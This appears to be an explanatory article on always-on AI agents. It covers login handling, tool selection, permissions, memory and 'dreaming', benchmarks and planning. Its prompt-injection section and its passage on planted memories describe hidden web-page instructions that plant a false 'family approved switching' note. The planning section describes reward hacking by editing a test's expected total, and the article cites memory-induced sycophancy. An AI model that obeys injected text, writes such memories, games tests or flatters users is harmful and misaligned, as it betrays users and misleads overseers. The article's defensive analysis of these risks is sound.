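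The password goes to the browser without passing through the model, so a malicious page can't trick the model into revealing it. OpenAI also uses a second model to check each sign-in request in the cloud browser for signs of phishing before the user sees it. Neither protection covers a password the user pastes into the chat.

Hiding the password does less to prevent misuse of the account, because once signed in, the dot stays signed in until the login expires. A single approval can therefore cover many later visits, in which the dot can see and click anything the account holder can, subject to OpenAI's other controls. To end this access early, the user has to clear the site's cookies in the cloud browser's settings.

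OpenAI's Wallet feature, which Ortiz reports is now available to Plus subscribers in the United States, completes purchases inside ChatGPT once the user approves them. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses so that users can forward them messages to deal with. These addresses could also receive messages from strangers, unless OpenAI restricts who may write to them.

### Choosing among thousands of tools

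The simplest harness puts the descriptions of all tools in the prompt. The model, not a separate program, selects a tool by predicting the call as it would any other text, so a vague description can lead to the wrong choice.

Tool descriptions also take up space in a model's context window. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that five connectors with 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before a conversation began, or roughly 950 tokens per tool. If each of the 4,000 apps had ten tools of that size, their descriptions would total about 38 million tokens. A context window of one million tokens would hold descriptions of only about 1,050 of the 40,000 tools, leaving no room for the task.

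Tool search avoids this by keeping most tool descriptions outside the context window. The prompt includes a search tool and perhaps a few tools that the agent uses constantly. To pay the bill, the model searches for something like "pay utility bill". The harness adds the few closest matches from an index of descriptions to the prompt, and the model chooses among those tools.

Selection then has two stages, and either can fail. If the search finds the right tool 95% of the time, and the model picks it from those results 95% of the time, the agent gets the right tool about 90% of the time. After a failed search, a good agent might search again or try the provider's website, while a worse one would use whichever tool in the results looked closest.

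Tool search still improved accuracy in Anthropic's tests with large collections of tools, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points mainly because it made fewer errors to begin with; search removed about 42% of them, compared with about half of Opus 4's. Showing a model fewer irrelevant tools evidently helps it choose, besides saving space.

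Anthropic has since replaced both models, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do. They also measure accuracy with tools generally, and an agent can choose the right tool but enter the wrong amount.

Small error rates matter more in long jobs. If an agent makes the right choice 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets through ten choices without an error about 82% of the time, and 50 choices only about 36%. The agent can recover from many errors, such as looking for bills in the calendar app, because the model reads the result of each action. A payment from the wrong account may be harder to reverse.

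Users can remove some of the uncertainty by choosing the tool themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025), users can start an app by name, or ChatGPT can suggest one at a suitable moment. Some requests have no single correct app. If a user has connected two food-delivery apps and asks for dinner, a benchmark can't determine which one the agent should open, although the choice would matter a great deal to both companies.

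An agent also has to choose between kinds of tools. ChatGPT decides by itself when to use the cloud browser and when to use a connected app. Shipper's early dot had trouble with this sort of choice. But it passed the test for reaching many tools when Shipper asked only about a flight and it noticed that the flight clashed with a meeting request in Slack.

### What an agent may do without asking

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists access and permissions separately from the review and approval of actions, which is roughly the division between reach and authority. OpenAI's default rules for the internet bill would work like this:

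| Step | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Open the provider's website for the first time | the agent asks for permission |
| Sign in | the user approves a saved login or types the password into a secure form |
| Return next month | no new sign-in, unless the login has expired |
| Pay the bill on the website | the agent asks for confirmation |
| Transfer money from a bank account | the user has to take over and do it |
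| Change the account's password | the user has to take over and do it |

Different rules can therefore apply to the same $75 payment, depending on how it is made. The agent can pay on the provider's website after getting confirmation, but it must leave a transfer through the bank's website to the user.

Users can change when ChatGPT asks for permission to open a new site. With "Auto approve", it checks the site's address and asks only if the address seems unsafe. With "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against, it can open any site without asking. Users can also allow or block particular sites, and these choices override the general setting. Even on sites ChatGPT is allowed to open, users must still confirm important actions.

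Ordinary code can easily enforce the rule about new websites by comparing an address with a list. The rule about important actions is harder to enforce because the system must first recognize them. OpenAI says ChatGPT is "designed to" ask before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or other commitment. But a button labeled "Continue" may lead to another page or submit an order. Canceling an old internet plan may be easy to reverse, unless the provider no longer offers that price.

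Users can add their own restrictions, such as the Custom Rules in dots. A rule's reliability depends on how the harness applies it. If a payment tool has a field for the amount, code can enforce "ask before paying more than $80" every time. A model has to judge each message to apply "don't send my landlord anything rude", because code can't enforce that rule. In de Macedo's terms, only the payment rule is a control that works whether or not the model obeys.

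OpenAI also describes a separate check before dots act. In checks of this kind, a second model or program compares a proposed action with what the user asked for. This can catch mistakes that build up in the agent's reasoning over a long job. If the checker receives only the request and the proposed action, a misleading web page can't influence it directly. A checker that receives everything the agent has read has more information, but may be misled by the same false statements as the agent.

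ChatGPT's desktop app has a check of this kind for site tools, which a website offers to a visiting agent. Before each call, ChatGPT reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive. If a tool on the internet provider's page requested something from outside that page, such as last month's bank statement, ChatGPT would ask the user to verify the request. OpenAI also says that instructions from a website can't authorize ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions.

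According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, only owners or administrators of a Business or Enterprise workspace can add a custom MCP app, and each employee must then link an account before using it. An accounting app could therefore be available to a whole company while an individual dot has no access to it. The administrator's approval doesn't guarantee that the app is safe. Custom apps can include tools that change data as well as read it, and OpenAI tells administrators to monitor for attacks.

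### How the products differ

A dot begins on an isolated computer and gains more access as its user grants it. OpenClaw, by contrast, began as a program on its user's own Mac that could run commands and change files. Li and colleagues describe it as having system-level access.

A program normally has the permissions of the person who starts it. If the user can delete photos or open tax returns, so can the program, and the operating system doesn't check whether the instruction came from the user or from a language model. OpenClaw can therefore work with almost anything on the machine without a purpose-built connector. It does have an approval system, but the vulnerabilities that Li and colleagues document include ways around it.

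OpenClaw users can also extend the agent with skills, add-ons from a public marketplace called ClawHub. In its early months, the project didn't require code review before a skill was published. The security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. As the investigation widened, the total reached 1,184. Malicious add-ons are especially dangerous in an agent that already has access to its user's files.

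Li and colleagues argue that the features that made OpenClaw easy for beginners also caused its worst security problems. A nontechnical user could install one program, message it from a phone and add skills freely, with few permissions to set up. Li and colleagues compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran on the user's own computer and offered the security that large companies expect.

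OpenClaw's approach still has advantages. Its users can inspect the code and choose the model, and no company decides which apps they may connect. A careful user can also run it on a separate rented server that holds nothing private. But then the agent loses access to the files that made it useful, so the user has to add back whatever it needs, much as a dot's user does.

Meta's Muse can reach several of a user's machines more easily than a dot can. Voorhees notes that it can join a network on Tailscale, a service that links a person's devices privately over the internet. It can then contact any device the network's rules allow, but it may still need a password or other permission to do anything there.

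Google runs the email, calendar and document services that many people would otherwise have to connect to an agent, so its own agent, Gemini Spark, could have a wide reach without outside connectors. For users deciding between it and a dot, the number of apps each agent can reach matters less than which actions it takes in their inbox without asking.

### Prompt injection

An agent with access to email and the web reads text written by people who don't have its user's interests in mind. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions for the agent in text such as a web page, email or shared document, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user.

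The weakness arises because the user's request, the company's instructions and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text in one context window. A harness can label the web page as untrusted, and companies train models to ignore instructions in text labeled this way. But the model learned this behavior from examples and sometimes fails to follow it, whereas an operating system applies a file permission the same way every time.

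Traditional browsers treat web content as untrusted and restrict what it can do. In Fortune (2025), the security researcher Charlie Eriksen argued that browsers with built-in agents weaken this restriction "by allowing content to shape behavior, not just be displayed". Eriksen considered them fundamentally risky because users delegate authority to a system without strong isolation or a clear permission model. OpenAI's site permissions and confirmations for the cloud browser address part of this criticism, but a page's content still influences what the agent does next.

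How much damage an injection can do depends on what the agent can access and what it is allowed to do. Li and colleagues point to three conditions, together called the "lethal trifecta": the agent can read private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with or act on outside services. An agent that handles household bills meets all three, because it reads an inbox that strangers can write to and it can send email. If it could only read messages and save drafts for the user, a malicious email might still produce a bad draft, but the agent couldn't send it.

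Anthropic has published some of the clearest measurements of how often prompt injection succeeds. In August 2025 it tested an early version of Claude for the Chrome browser against 123 attempted prompt injections. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new protections and 11.2% of the time with them. That November it reported a success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with further safeguards, against an automated attacker that combined several known techniques. The tests were different, so the figures aren't precisely comparable, but the improvement was large. These results are at least a year old, and both attacks and models have changed since.

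Anthropic described a 1% success rate for attacks as a meaningful risk. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a million people have agents that each read 200 emails and web pages a day, and one text in 10,000 contains an attack. The agents would encounter 20,000 attacks a day, and if 1% succeeded, there would be 200 successful attacks a day, though each user would wait nearly 14 years for one on average. A real attacker could shorten that wait for a chosen victim by sending many hostile texts.

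A low rate on a test is also weak evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Attackers can study a defense and keep changing their approach until something works, so the defender has to stop every attempt. OpenAI expects attackers to keep developing new methods and uses several layers of defense: training models to recognize malicious instructions, monitoring that blocks attempts as they happen, and protections such as link checks and sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment. OpenAI writes in its help pages, which Xcelcor quotes, that its defenses for dots reduce the risk of an unwanted action "but they do not eliminate it".

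Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, worries that talk of layered defenses gives people a false sense of security. Discussing OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025, he argued that if an attack is harder but still possible, somebody will get through. He is probably right about a product with millions of users. Layers are still worth having, because 200 successful attacks a day are much better than 4,000. But they don't justify giving an agent authority that would be disastrous if an attacker gained control of it. Even if a user can expect to go 14 years before an attack succeeds, that is little reassurance when the attack could take their savings.

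### Narrow permissions or fewer questions?

The obvious response is to give agents as little access as possible, which OpenAI has recommended to users of its browser. According to Fortune, OpenAI advises users to give an agent specific instructions instead of telling it to "take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. The browser has a logged-out mode for tasks that need no account, and a "Watch mode" in which the user must confirm sensitive actions such as sending messages. OpenAI considered the logged-in mode most suitable for well-defined actions on very trusted sites.

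That advice doesn't fit always-on agents very well. A person who asks a browser to add ingredients to a shopping cart can name the site and watch. But OpenAI advertises dots as "built to handle everything", and a user can't write specific instructions for a problem that only the dot has detected.

Constant approval requests also take up the user's time and delay the agent's work. If an agent requests approval 60 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to answer, the user spends ten minutes a day on approvals. That is a third of the half hour of work the agent might save. A request sent at three in the morning has to wait until the user wakes up, and by then a price-match offer may have expired.

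A more serious problem is that people may stop reading the requests. Suppose one in every 1,000 is a mistake or an attack. At 60 requests a day, the user would see a bad one about every 17 days, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones. Few people would still be checking the details by then. If software could approve 58 routine actions a day and pass on only the two riskiest, the user would see about 33 requests in the same period and would be much more likely to catch the bad one, provided it was among them.

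Voorhees found the new dot's questions natural and became comfortable letting it do more, which suggests that requests don't have to be annoying. But those were requests for access, which a user typically answers once for each tool. Requests to approve individual actions recur every time the agent acts, and a few days with a new product is too short to get tired of them.

A permission can be narrow and still require few questions. For the internet bill, the user could let the agent pay this provider up to $80 once a month from one account. The agent would pay the usual $60 or the new $75 without asking, and would stop if the bill rose to $95. It could pay at most $960 a year, all of it to a company the household already uses. With permission to "pay my bills", the agent would ask just as few questions, but a single fake invoice could cost far more.

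This works only if ordinary code checks the recipient, the account and the amount. If the model checks them, a convincing fake invoice might fool it about all three. The payment method also has to let the code read these details. A payment tool can have separate fields for the recipient and the amount, but when the agent clicks a button on a website, code may have no reliable way to find out what the click will pay for.

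Many useful jobs can't be controlled with a rule as simple as an $80 limit. A rule can restrict who receives an agent's emails and how many it sends, but it can't easily ensure that they are tactful or don't reveal too much. In the HALO tests, Claude Opus 5.5 added details to a two-word message. Code could have enforced the exact wording, but most people want an agent that can write the message for them. For those messages, the safer default is for the agent to write a draft and the user to send it.

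## What an agent keeps between sessions

If an agent drafts an email to an internet provider on Monday and the reply arrives on Friday, the session that produced the draft may be long over. Friday's session starts with the same model, but the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, contain nothing about the email. Anything the agent can use from Monday has to reach the model as text or already be on the computer it works with.

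According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every session on the company's hosted service begins with a fresh context, and anything the agent built up disappears when the session ends. A developer can prevent this by attaching a memory store, a collection of text files. Other systems, such as Cloudflare's, keep state in a database. A computer's saved state can also persist, such as the login that keeps a dot signed in to the provider's website.

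### One fact across three sessions

Suppose the household's agent runs on Anthropic's service, and in October the user tells it that the internet plan costs $60 a month. The agent can use the attached store like any other folder on its computer. The model requests a command that creates a file there, and the harness saves the price and the date in it before the session ends.

In November a bill for $75 starts a second session. The harness adds a description of the store and its location to the prompt, but not the files, so the model has to open the file to find the old price, and it could skip this step. For a related feature called the memory tool, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to check the memory folder before doing anything else and to record progress along the way in case the context is reset. The agent finds the $60 price, warns the user and changes the price in the file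 to $75.

The agent also asks the provider for a refund, which takes six emails and fails. Before the session ends, it summarizes the exchange in one line: "$75 since November; refund refused." This line takes little compute for later sessions to read, but it leaves out who refused the refund and when, which the family would need for a complaint.

In March the family changes providers, and in a third session the agent deletes the file. Later sessions won't find it in the store, but Anthropic's service saves a version of a file at every change and keeps these versions for at least 30 days, even after the agent deletes the file. A developer who needs to remove the text sooner has to redact the old versions separately. The transcripts of the first two sessions also contain the price, and they stay until somebody deletes them.

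This agent had to look for its memory, but a harness can also supply it. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, separates the two methods. In recall, the model decides when to search the stored knowledge. In injection, the harness adds relevant memories to the prompt before the model runs. Recall fails if the model doesn't search. Injection avoids that problem, but uses tokens on every run and can fill the prompt with facts unrelated to the job. The toolkit can also extract memories from messages, so the agent doesn't have to decide what to write down.

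### Facts, unfinished work, procedures and goals

Researchers often borrow their terms for memory from psychology. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions about building designs, divides long-term memory into facts and preferences, records of particular events, and skills. Dividing memory by how it is used is more helpful for an agent that works while its user is away.

| What persists | In the household | Where companies document it |
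|---|---|---|
| Facts about the user | the internet plan costs $75 | ChatGPT; Microsoft's agent service; Claude Managed Agents |
| Work in progress | the provider hasn't answered the refund request | Anthropic's memory tool and its programming harness |
| Learned procedures | the provider's bills download only as images, so the agent has to convert them | Claude Managed Agents; Claude Cowork; Codex |
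| Standing goals | keep spending under $4,000 a month | OpenAI advertises dots that work towards goals; on Anthropic's service a goal can be a text file like any other |

Facts about the user are the most familiar kind of information that agents keep. Microsoft offers a memory service in preview that retains preferences and conversation history. Developers can set memories to expire after a given time, which suits temporary details such as a hotel booking but not lasting ones such as an allergy.

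Records of work in progress matter most in long jobs. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) describes how Anthropic dealt with programming agents that lost track of their work between sessions, did the same work twice or declared a project finished too early. The first agent sets up a list of features, a code repository and a progress file. In each later session, an agent reads these, makes a small addition and leaves the code working.

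A procedure is more general than either, because the agent can reuse it on a different task. Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, told Anthropic that its agents retain workarounds for particular file types. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents improve with experience, reports that Claude Cowork and Codex also have predefined workflows for memories and skills, and that the agent can choose what to keep within them.

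Of the things an agent keeps between sessions, standing goals get the least separate treatment. Anthropic's examples of what a store can hold include user preferences, project conventions, earlier mistakes and background knowledge, but not goals. A developer can add a goal as another text file, but by default the agent can edit it like everything else in the store. To protect a goal such as a $4,000 limit, the developer can put it in a second, read-only store, where the file system rejects any change.

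### What "dreaming" does

An agent's notes pile up because each session adds what seems useful at the time. After a few months, a store may contain the $60 price, the $75 price and three copies of the provider's phone number. OpenAI and Anthropic both deal with this through a background process they call dreaming, in which a language model reads old notes and conversations and writes a new set of notes. The process doesn't change the model's weights.

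OpenAI's *Dreaming* divides the history of ChatGPT's memory into three stages. The first, from April 2024, saved facts mostly when users asked it to. In April 2025, OpenAI added a first form of dreaming, which drew on past conversations in the background but still needed the list of saved facts. The third, released in June 2026, can work without that list. It can also revise a memory as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT stops suggesting restaurants there.

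OpenAI began the rollout with Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States and planned to add other countries and free accounts over the following weeks. It had cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored and correct it.

ChatGPT's success rate at recalling facts about a user rose from 41.5% for the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026 on OpenAI's own test, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and its score for staying current rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a single year, a larger gain than factual recall made over the same period.

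These are big improvements, although better underlying models could explain part of them. The remaining errors matter more for a dot than for a chatbot. A chatbot that misses about one fact in six gives some generic answers, while a dot with the same memory could book a vegetarian a table at a steakhouse.

Anthropic announced its version on May 6, 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported. It is for developers who build agents on Anthropic's hosted service and was still a research preview in mid-November. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, each run, called a dream, takes one memory store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. Over minutes to a few hours, it merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest value and adds patterns that no single session would show. It saves the result as a new store and leaves the old one unchanged,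 so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

The limit of 100 transcripts covers 100 days for an agent that runs one session a day, but only about two days for an always-on agent that starts a new session every half hour. A dream can also restore deleted information from old transcripts. If it reads the October conversation about the $60 plan, it might put that price back into the store after the family has changed providers.

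Harvey reported that in its own tests, its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming as without it. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so the rate without dreaming was at most about 17%. The agents may have kept running into the same few obstacles, such as an awkward file type, in which case one good note could help them complete many more tasks. An agent that already completes 80% of its tasks can't improve nearly as much.

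Each time an agent rewrites its memory, it can lose information. Suppose a fact survives each nightly rewrite with probability 0.98. If the nights are independent, it survives 30 of them with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. To have a 90% chance of lasting all 30 nights, it would need to survive each one with probability 0.9965.

The 0.98 figure is invented, and real losses wouldn't be independent. If the nightly process drops a fact that the user mentions every week, it can recover the fact from recent conversations. It couldn't recover a penicillin allergy mentioned once, two years ago, in the same way. Keeping the old store, as Anthropic does, makes the loss reversible if somebody notices it.

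### Where the 39% gain comes from

A widely repeated claim is that memory improved agents' performance by 39%. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* is the primary source. It introduced the memory tool and context editing alongside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Context editing removes old tool results, such as the full text of web pages the agent no longer needs, when the context window is nearly full.

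Anthropic tested agents on an internal set of complex search tasks. Agents with both memory and context editing performed 39% better than a baseline, and agents with context editing alone performed 29% better. Anthropic gave no result for memory alone.

If the baseline score is 100, context editing raises it to 129, and adding memory raises it to 139. Most of the 39% gain therefore came from deleting text from the context window, and memory added about 8% on top of that. Memory might have helped more by itself, since both features help keep the context window from filling up. These scores are weak evidence about whether an agent can use what it learned months earlier, because an agent can also use the memory tool to save its place within one long search.

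### Benchmarks of long-term memory

Older memory tests mostly ask questions about long conversations. An agent can answer those questions correctly and still fail to use the same facts when it has to act. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) therefore scored agents on their actions. In one customer-support task, for example, the customer and the agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session, the agent has to refund the agreed amount, which appears nowhere in that session's materials.

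Agents without memory succeeded on none of these tasks, while agents with memory succeeded on 55% to 100% of the easy ones, depending on the kind of memory and the type of work. In the hardest version, the fact changed between sessions and the agent had to use the latest value. The table gives GPT-4.1 mini's results on this version, as a range across customer support, IT operations and personal assistance.

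| Kind of memory | How it handles a changed price | Success on updated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay | the model rereads all the old transcripts in order | 95–100% |
| Fact store | the new price overwrites the old one | 75–100% |
| Summary | a model rewrites its summary after every session | 70–100% |
| Fact store plus retrieval | both of these at once | 50–80% |
| Retrieval | a search returns the passages closest in meaning | 35–70% |

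Retrieval does badly because a search for "internet price" finds an entry for $60 and an entry for $75 equally well, and nothing shows which is newer. Adding retrieval to a fact store made it worse, because the search brought back old values that the store had overwritten. This is good evidence for having a model rewrite the notes, as dreaming does, at least for facts that change.

Replaying the full history worked best but cost the most. On the easy support tasks, a session cost $0.00126 with replay, $0.00066 with a fact store and $0.00046 with no memory. The histories were only a few sessions long, and replay gets more expensive with each session.

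In 55 cases, the search returned the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The true count is probably a little higher than 30, because the automatic check missed some cases where the agent had reformatted the value. GPT-4.1 mini is an old and small model by late 2026, though Mishra and Mishra found the same general pattern in a smaller test of Claude Sonnet 5.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests the kind of knowledge an employee picks up by using the same software for months. The researchers collected records of agents working on a shopping site, a forum and an office system, then wrote 451 questions about how these sites behave. Each memory system selects evidence from a history of these records, and a fixed model answers from that evidence. The longest histories contain about 500 records and 115 million tokens, more than a hundred times what fits in a one-million-token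 context window.

Models given no history answered at most 14.1% of questions correctly in a preliminary test. The best ordinary retrieval system reached 48.5%. Codex, which searched the records as files, reached 69.3%, and a version with extra instructions and helper programs reached 72.5%. The success of file search supports Anthropic's choice to present memory to agents as a folder. However, Codex took about three minutes per question, which is fine for overnight work but too slow for a conversation.

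Some of this knowledge was hard to use even when retrieval wasn't a problem. When Wu and colleagues gave Codex only the records that contained the answer, it correctly answered 98.6% of the questions about fixed features of a site, but only 51.7% of those about recurring pitfalls. Unlike the position of a button, a pitfall usually can't be read directly and has to be worked out from what went wrong.

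*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to testing whether an agent gets better at a job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same role. In one, an engineer reviews an old chip design, diagnoses a bug in it, adapts the fix, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments use findings and methods from earlier ones. The agent keeps its notes throughout, and its weights stay fixed.

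Claude Code with Opus 5 did best of the 17 combinations of model and harness, passing 47.7% of the 600 levels and completing all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. Each combination could revise its work once after feedback, which raised the score by a median of 5.3 points.

The 47.7% score understates how often agents pass the levels they attempt. An agent must satisfy every item on a checklist to pass a level, and failing one level counts as failing all later ones. An agent that passed 75% of the levels it attempted would finish 24% of the tasks and pass 46% of all levels, which is very close to the actual result. The score by itself also doesn't separate learning from general ability, because a stronger model would pass more levels even if it learned nothing from the earlier ones.

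### Stale, false and planted memories

An agent may act on a stored record that was once true but is now out of date. For example, it may send a parcel to an old address, whereas with no address stored it would have to ask for one. When Mishra and Mishra deliberately made 30% of the stored records out of date, the success rate of the combined fact store and retrieval system fell by 25 points.

A false memory is a record of something that was never true. For example, if a user jokes about moving to Antarctica, the extraction step might save it as a plan, and the agent might start looking for heavy coats. In the tests with outdated records, a language model that extracted facts accepted some bad records that a simpler, rule-based program had rejected. The model's flexibility helps it interpret unusual phrasing but also makes it more likely to accept nonsense.

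Some conflicts in an agent's memory can't be resolved by keeping the latest value. One parent may want the cheapest internet plan and the other the fastest, and neither preference is out of date. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests agents on conflicts that have no correct resolution. It also cites work on "memory-induced sycophancy", in which an agent becomes more likely to tell users what they want to hear when it has stored information about them.

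Planted memories are the most dangerous kind because an attacker chooses what they say. i-SCOOP warns that a successful prompt injection could write malicious content into a store that the agent can edit. For example, a page comparing internet providers might contain a hidden instruction to save the note "The family has approved switching to BestNet." The note has no other effect in that session, but three weeks later the agent reads it in a new session, where it looks like any other record of the family's wishes. A defense that checks web pages for suspicious instructions won't help at that point, because the page is no longer in the context.

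A read-only store blocks this, but it also keeps the agent from learning. A compromise is to let the agent read web pages only in sessions that can't change its memory, and to require approval for any note that gives the agent permission to do something. Anthropic's version history links each change to the session that made it, so the developer can later find the session that wrote the note about BestNet and restore the earlier text. Dreaming could make this harder if it copies the note into a new store in different words.

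### Are stored notes a kind of learning?

*Continual Learning Exam* describes an agent by its weights, θ, and its stored state, *s*. An experience *e* updates them through some procedure *U*:

(θₙ₊₁, *s*ₙ₊₁) = *U*(θₙ, *s*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Ordinary training changes θ, while notes, skills and dreaming change only *s*. Under the benchmark's definition, either kind of change counts as learning if it improves later work and preserves useful abilities.

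The memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic describe all change *s* rather than the model's weights. It is unknown whether any deployed agent updates its weights from an individual user's sessions, since a company could do this without announcing it. Training the next model on many customers' conversations is different, because every user would then get the same new weights.

There are good reasons to be slow about storing what an agent learns in its model's weights. Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on new material can overwrite what it learned before, which is now called catastrophic forgetting. Separate weights for each user would also take about a terabyte of storage per person for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Researchers have reduced both problems by freezing the main model and training a small set of extra parameters. Deleting a fact,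 such as the details of an internet plan, remains easier with notes because a user can't open a set of weights and remove it.

Research systems suggest that memory stored in parameters can still be useful. *RPMem* (2026) trains such a memory to carry information about a user across sessions. In tests with five language models, it scored 5.95 to 20.41 percentage points higher than giving the model either no history or the full history, whichever did better. The tests measured how well the systems remembered users' preferences, so they don't show that an agent can learn an occupation this way.

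A comparison with a person makes it easy to argue that keeping notes isn't learning. Someone who couldn't form new memories but read a notebook every morning could keep appointments and recognize a neighbor from a description. We would still hesitate to say that this person had learned the neighbor's face. An agent is in the same position at the start of every session. It has to find the right note and act on it, and in tests by Mishra and Mishra it failed to act on nearly half of the correct updated values that a search had found.

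The reply is that learning should be judged by later behavior. If an agent fails to download a bill in October and succeeds in November because of what happened the first time, its performance has improved through experience. It makes no difference to the family whether a weight or a file changed. The notebook comparison may also understate the agent's abilities, since it can read a thousand pages of notes in seconds.

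The reply is convincing for facts and for procedures that can be put into words, such as "Convert the bill before reading it", which works as well in a file as anywhere else. It is less convincing for judgment, such as knowing which of 20 small problems in a set of accounts deserves attention. An experienced bookkeeper often can't write down how to do this, and a model may not be able to extract it from 100 transcripts either. The low score for recurring pitfalls in *LongMemEval-V2* is some evidence for this, though the agent still got half of them right.

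An experiment could narrow the disagreement. *Continual Learning Exam* lets researchers start an agent at any level, with the necessary files from earlier levels provided. They could compare an agent that had worked its way up to level 4 with an identical one that started there with the same files but no notes of its own. If the first did better, it would have gained something from working through the earlier levels.

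## Planning and replanning over long tasks

An agent's plan is a task list that the model writes and then rereads before each action. Like notes from an earlier attempt, the plan helps only if it changes what the agent does next. The model can skip or add steps, because the plan is only text and nothing forces the model to follow it.

Planning happens inside the agent's ordinary loop. The model writes steps, carries one out, and compares the outcome with the expected result. It then either continues to the next step or replans by rewriting the remaining ones. It can also hand a step to another agent.

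### A failed test, step by step

Suppose a developer has written a household budget program that imports statements from one bank, and asks an agent to make it work with a second bank. The agent reads the code and writes a plan:

1. Extend the program's statement reader to accept the second bank's files.
2. Write a test that imports a sample statement and compares the November total with the one the bank printed.
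3. Run all the program's tests.
4. Explain the new feature in the README.

At step 3 the new test fails. The bank's total is $3,912, but the program's is $3,410. The agent can't tell why from these two numbers, so it adds a step and prints every transaction the program assigned to November. Several payments from early in the month are missing because the program put them in other months. The second bank writes the day first, and the program read "03/11" as March 11 instead of November 3. Dates after the twelfth came out right because no month has a number above 12, so the program treated the first number as the day.

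The agent changes the reader to expect the day first and runs the tests again. The new test passes, but an old test for the first bank now fails because that bank writes the month first. Step 1 assumed a single date order for both banks, which cannot work. The agent replaces step 1 with a separate date setting for each bank, adds a test for each setting, and changes step 4 so that the README explains the settings. The agent made these revisions in response to a test result, without a person rewriting the plan.

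If there were 30 banks, the agent could ask helper agents to work out the date order for each. A helper reads the long statements in its own context window and returns two words, such as "day first". This saves space in the lead agent's context, but the answer doesn't show whether the helper was unsure. A short statement might contain only dates like 04/04, which fit either order. If the helper guesses without saying so, the lead agent is unlikely to catch a mistake.

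An agent could respond to the failed test in worse ways. It could rerun the test without changing anything, or it could make every test pass by changing the expected total from $3,912 to $3,410. Changing the total is a kind of replanning, since the agent finds another way to reach the stated goal after the first one fails. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task.

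### How errors add up

The value of correction is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *e* be the probability of an error at each step, *c* the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, and *n* the number of steps. If errors are independent, the probability that the whole job succeeds is

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

At 99% reliability per step, the error rate *e* is 0.01. Without correction, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the probability rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

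| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| half | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
| nine in ten | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can work about ten times as long before its chance of success falls to one half. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would have the same effect. Software suits agents partly because a test can reveal an error within seconds, so the agent can repair it before anything else depends on it.

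In real agents, an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, but the formula assumes it doesn't. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrates this. An agent running GPT-5 succeeded roughly half the time on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. METR runs each agent six times per task. If every attempt were a coin toss, all six would come out the same on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5⁶). Instead, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on about another third.

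The simple calculation can be too pessimistic if errors cluster in certain jobs. Suppose the agent makes no errors on half of all jobs and makes errors at 2% of steps on the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of finishing 100 steps without an error, averaged over both kinds of job, is 57% instead of 37%. Running the agent again after a failure helps less than expected, though, because the job is probably one that doesn't suit it.

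The 90% figure is more likely to be too high than too low, because it assumes that checks catch every kind of error equally well. Suppose the agent wrongly counts refunds as spending. It may make the same mistake in both the program and the test, and the program would then pass. If the agent misunderstands one task in five like this, it can succeed on at most 80% of tasks, however many small errors it fixes. If it succeeds on 90% of the others, its overall success rate would be about 72%. A separate grader, such as the one Anthropic offers developers, helps only if its rubric doesn't contain the same mistake.

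### METR's time horizon

Counting steps is a poor way to compare real tasks, because one step might be opening a file and another finding a security flaw. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. They attributed its growth up to then mainly to agents becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

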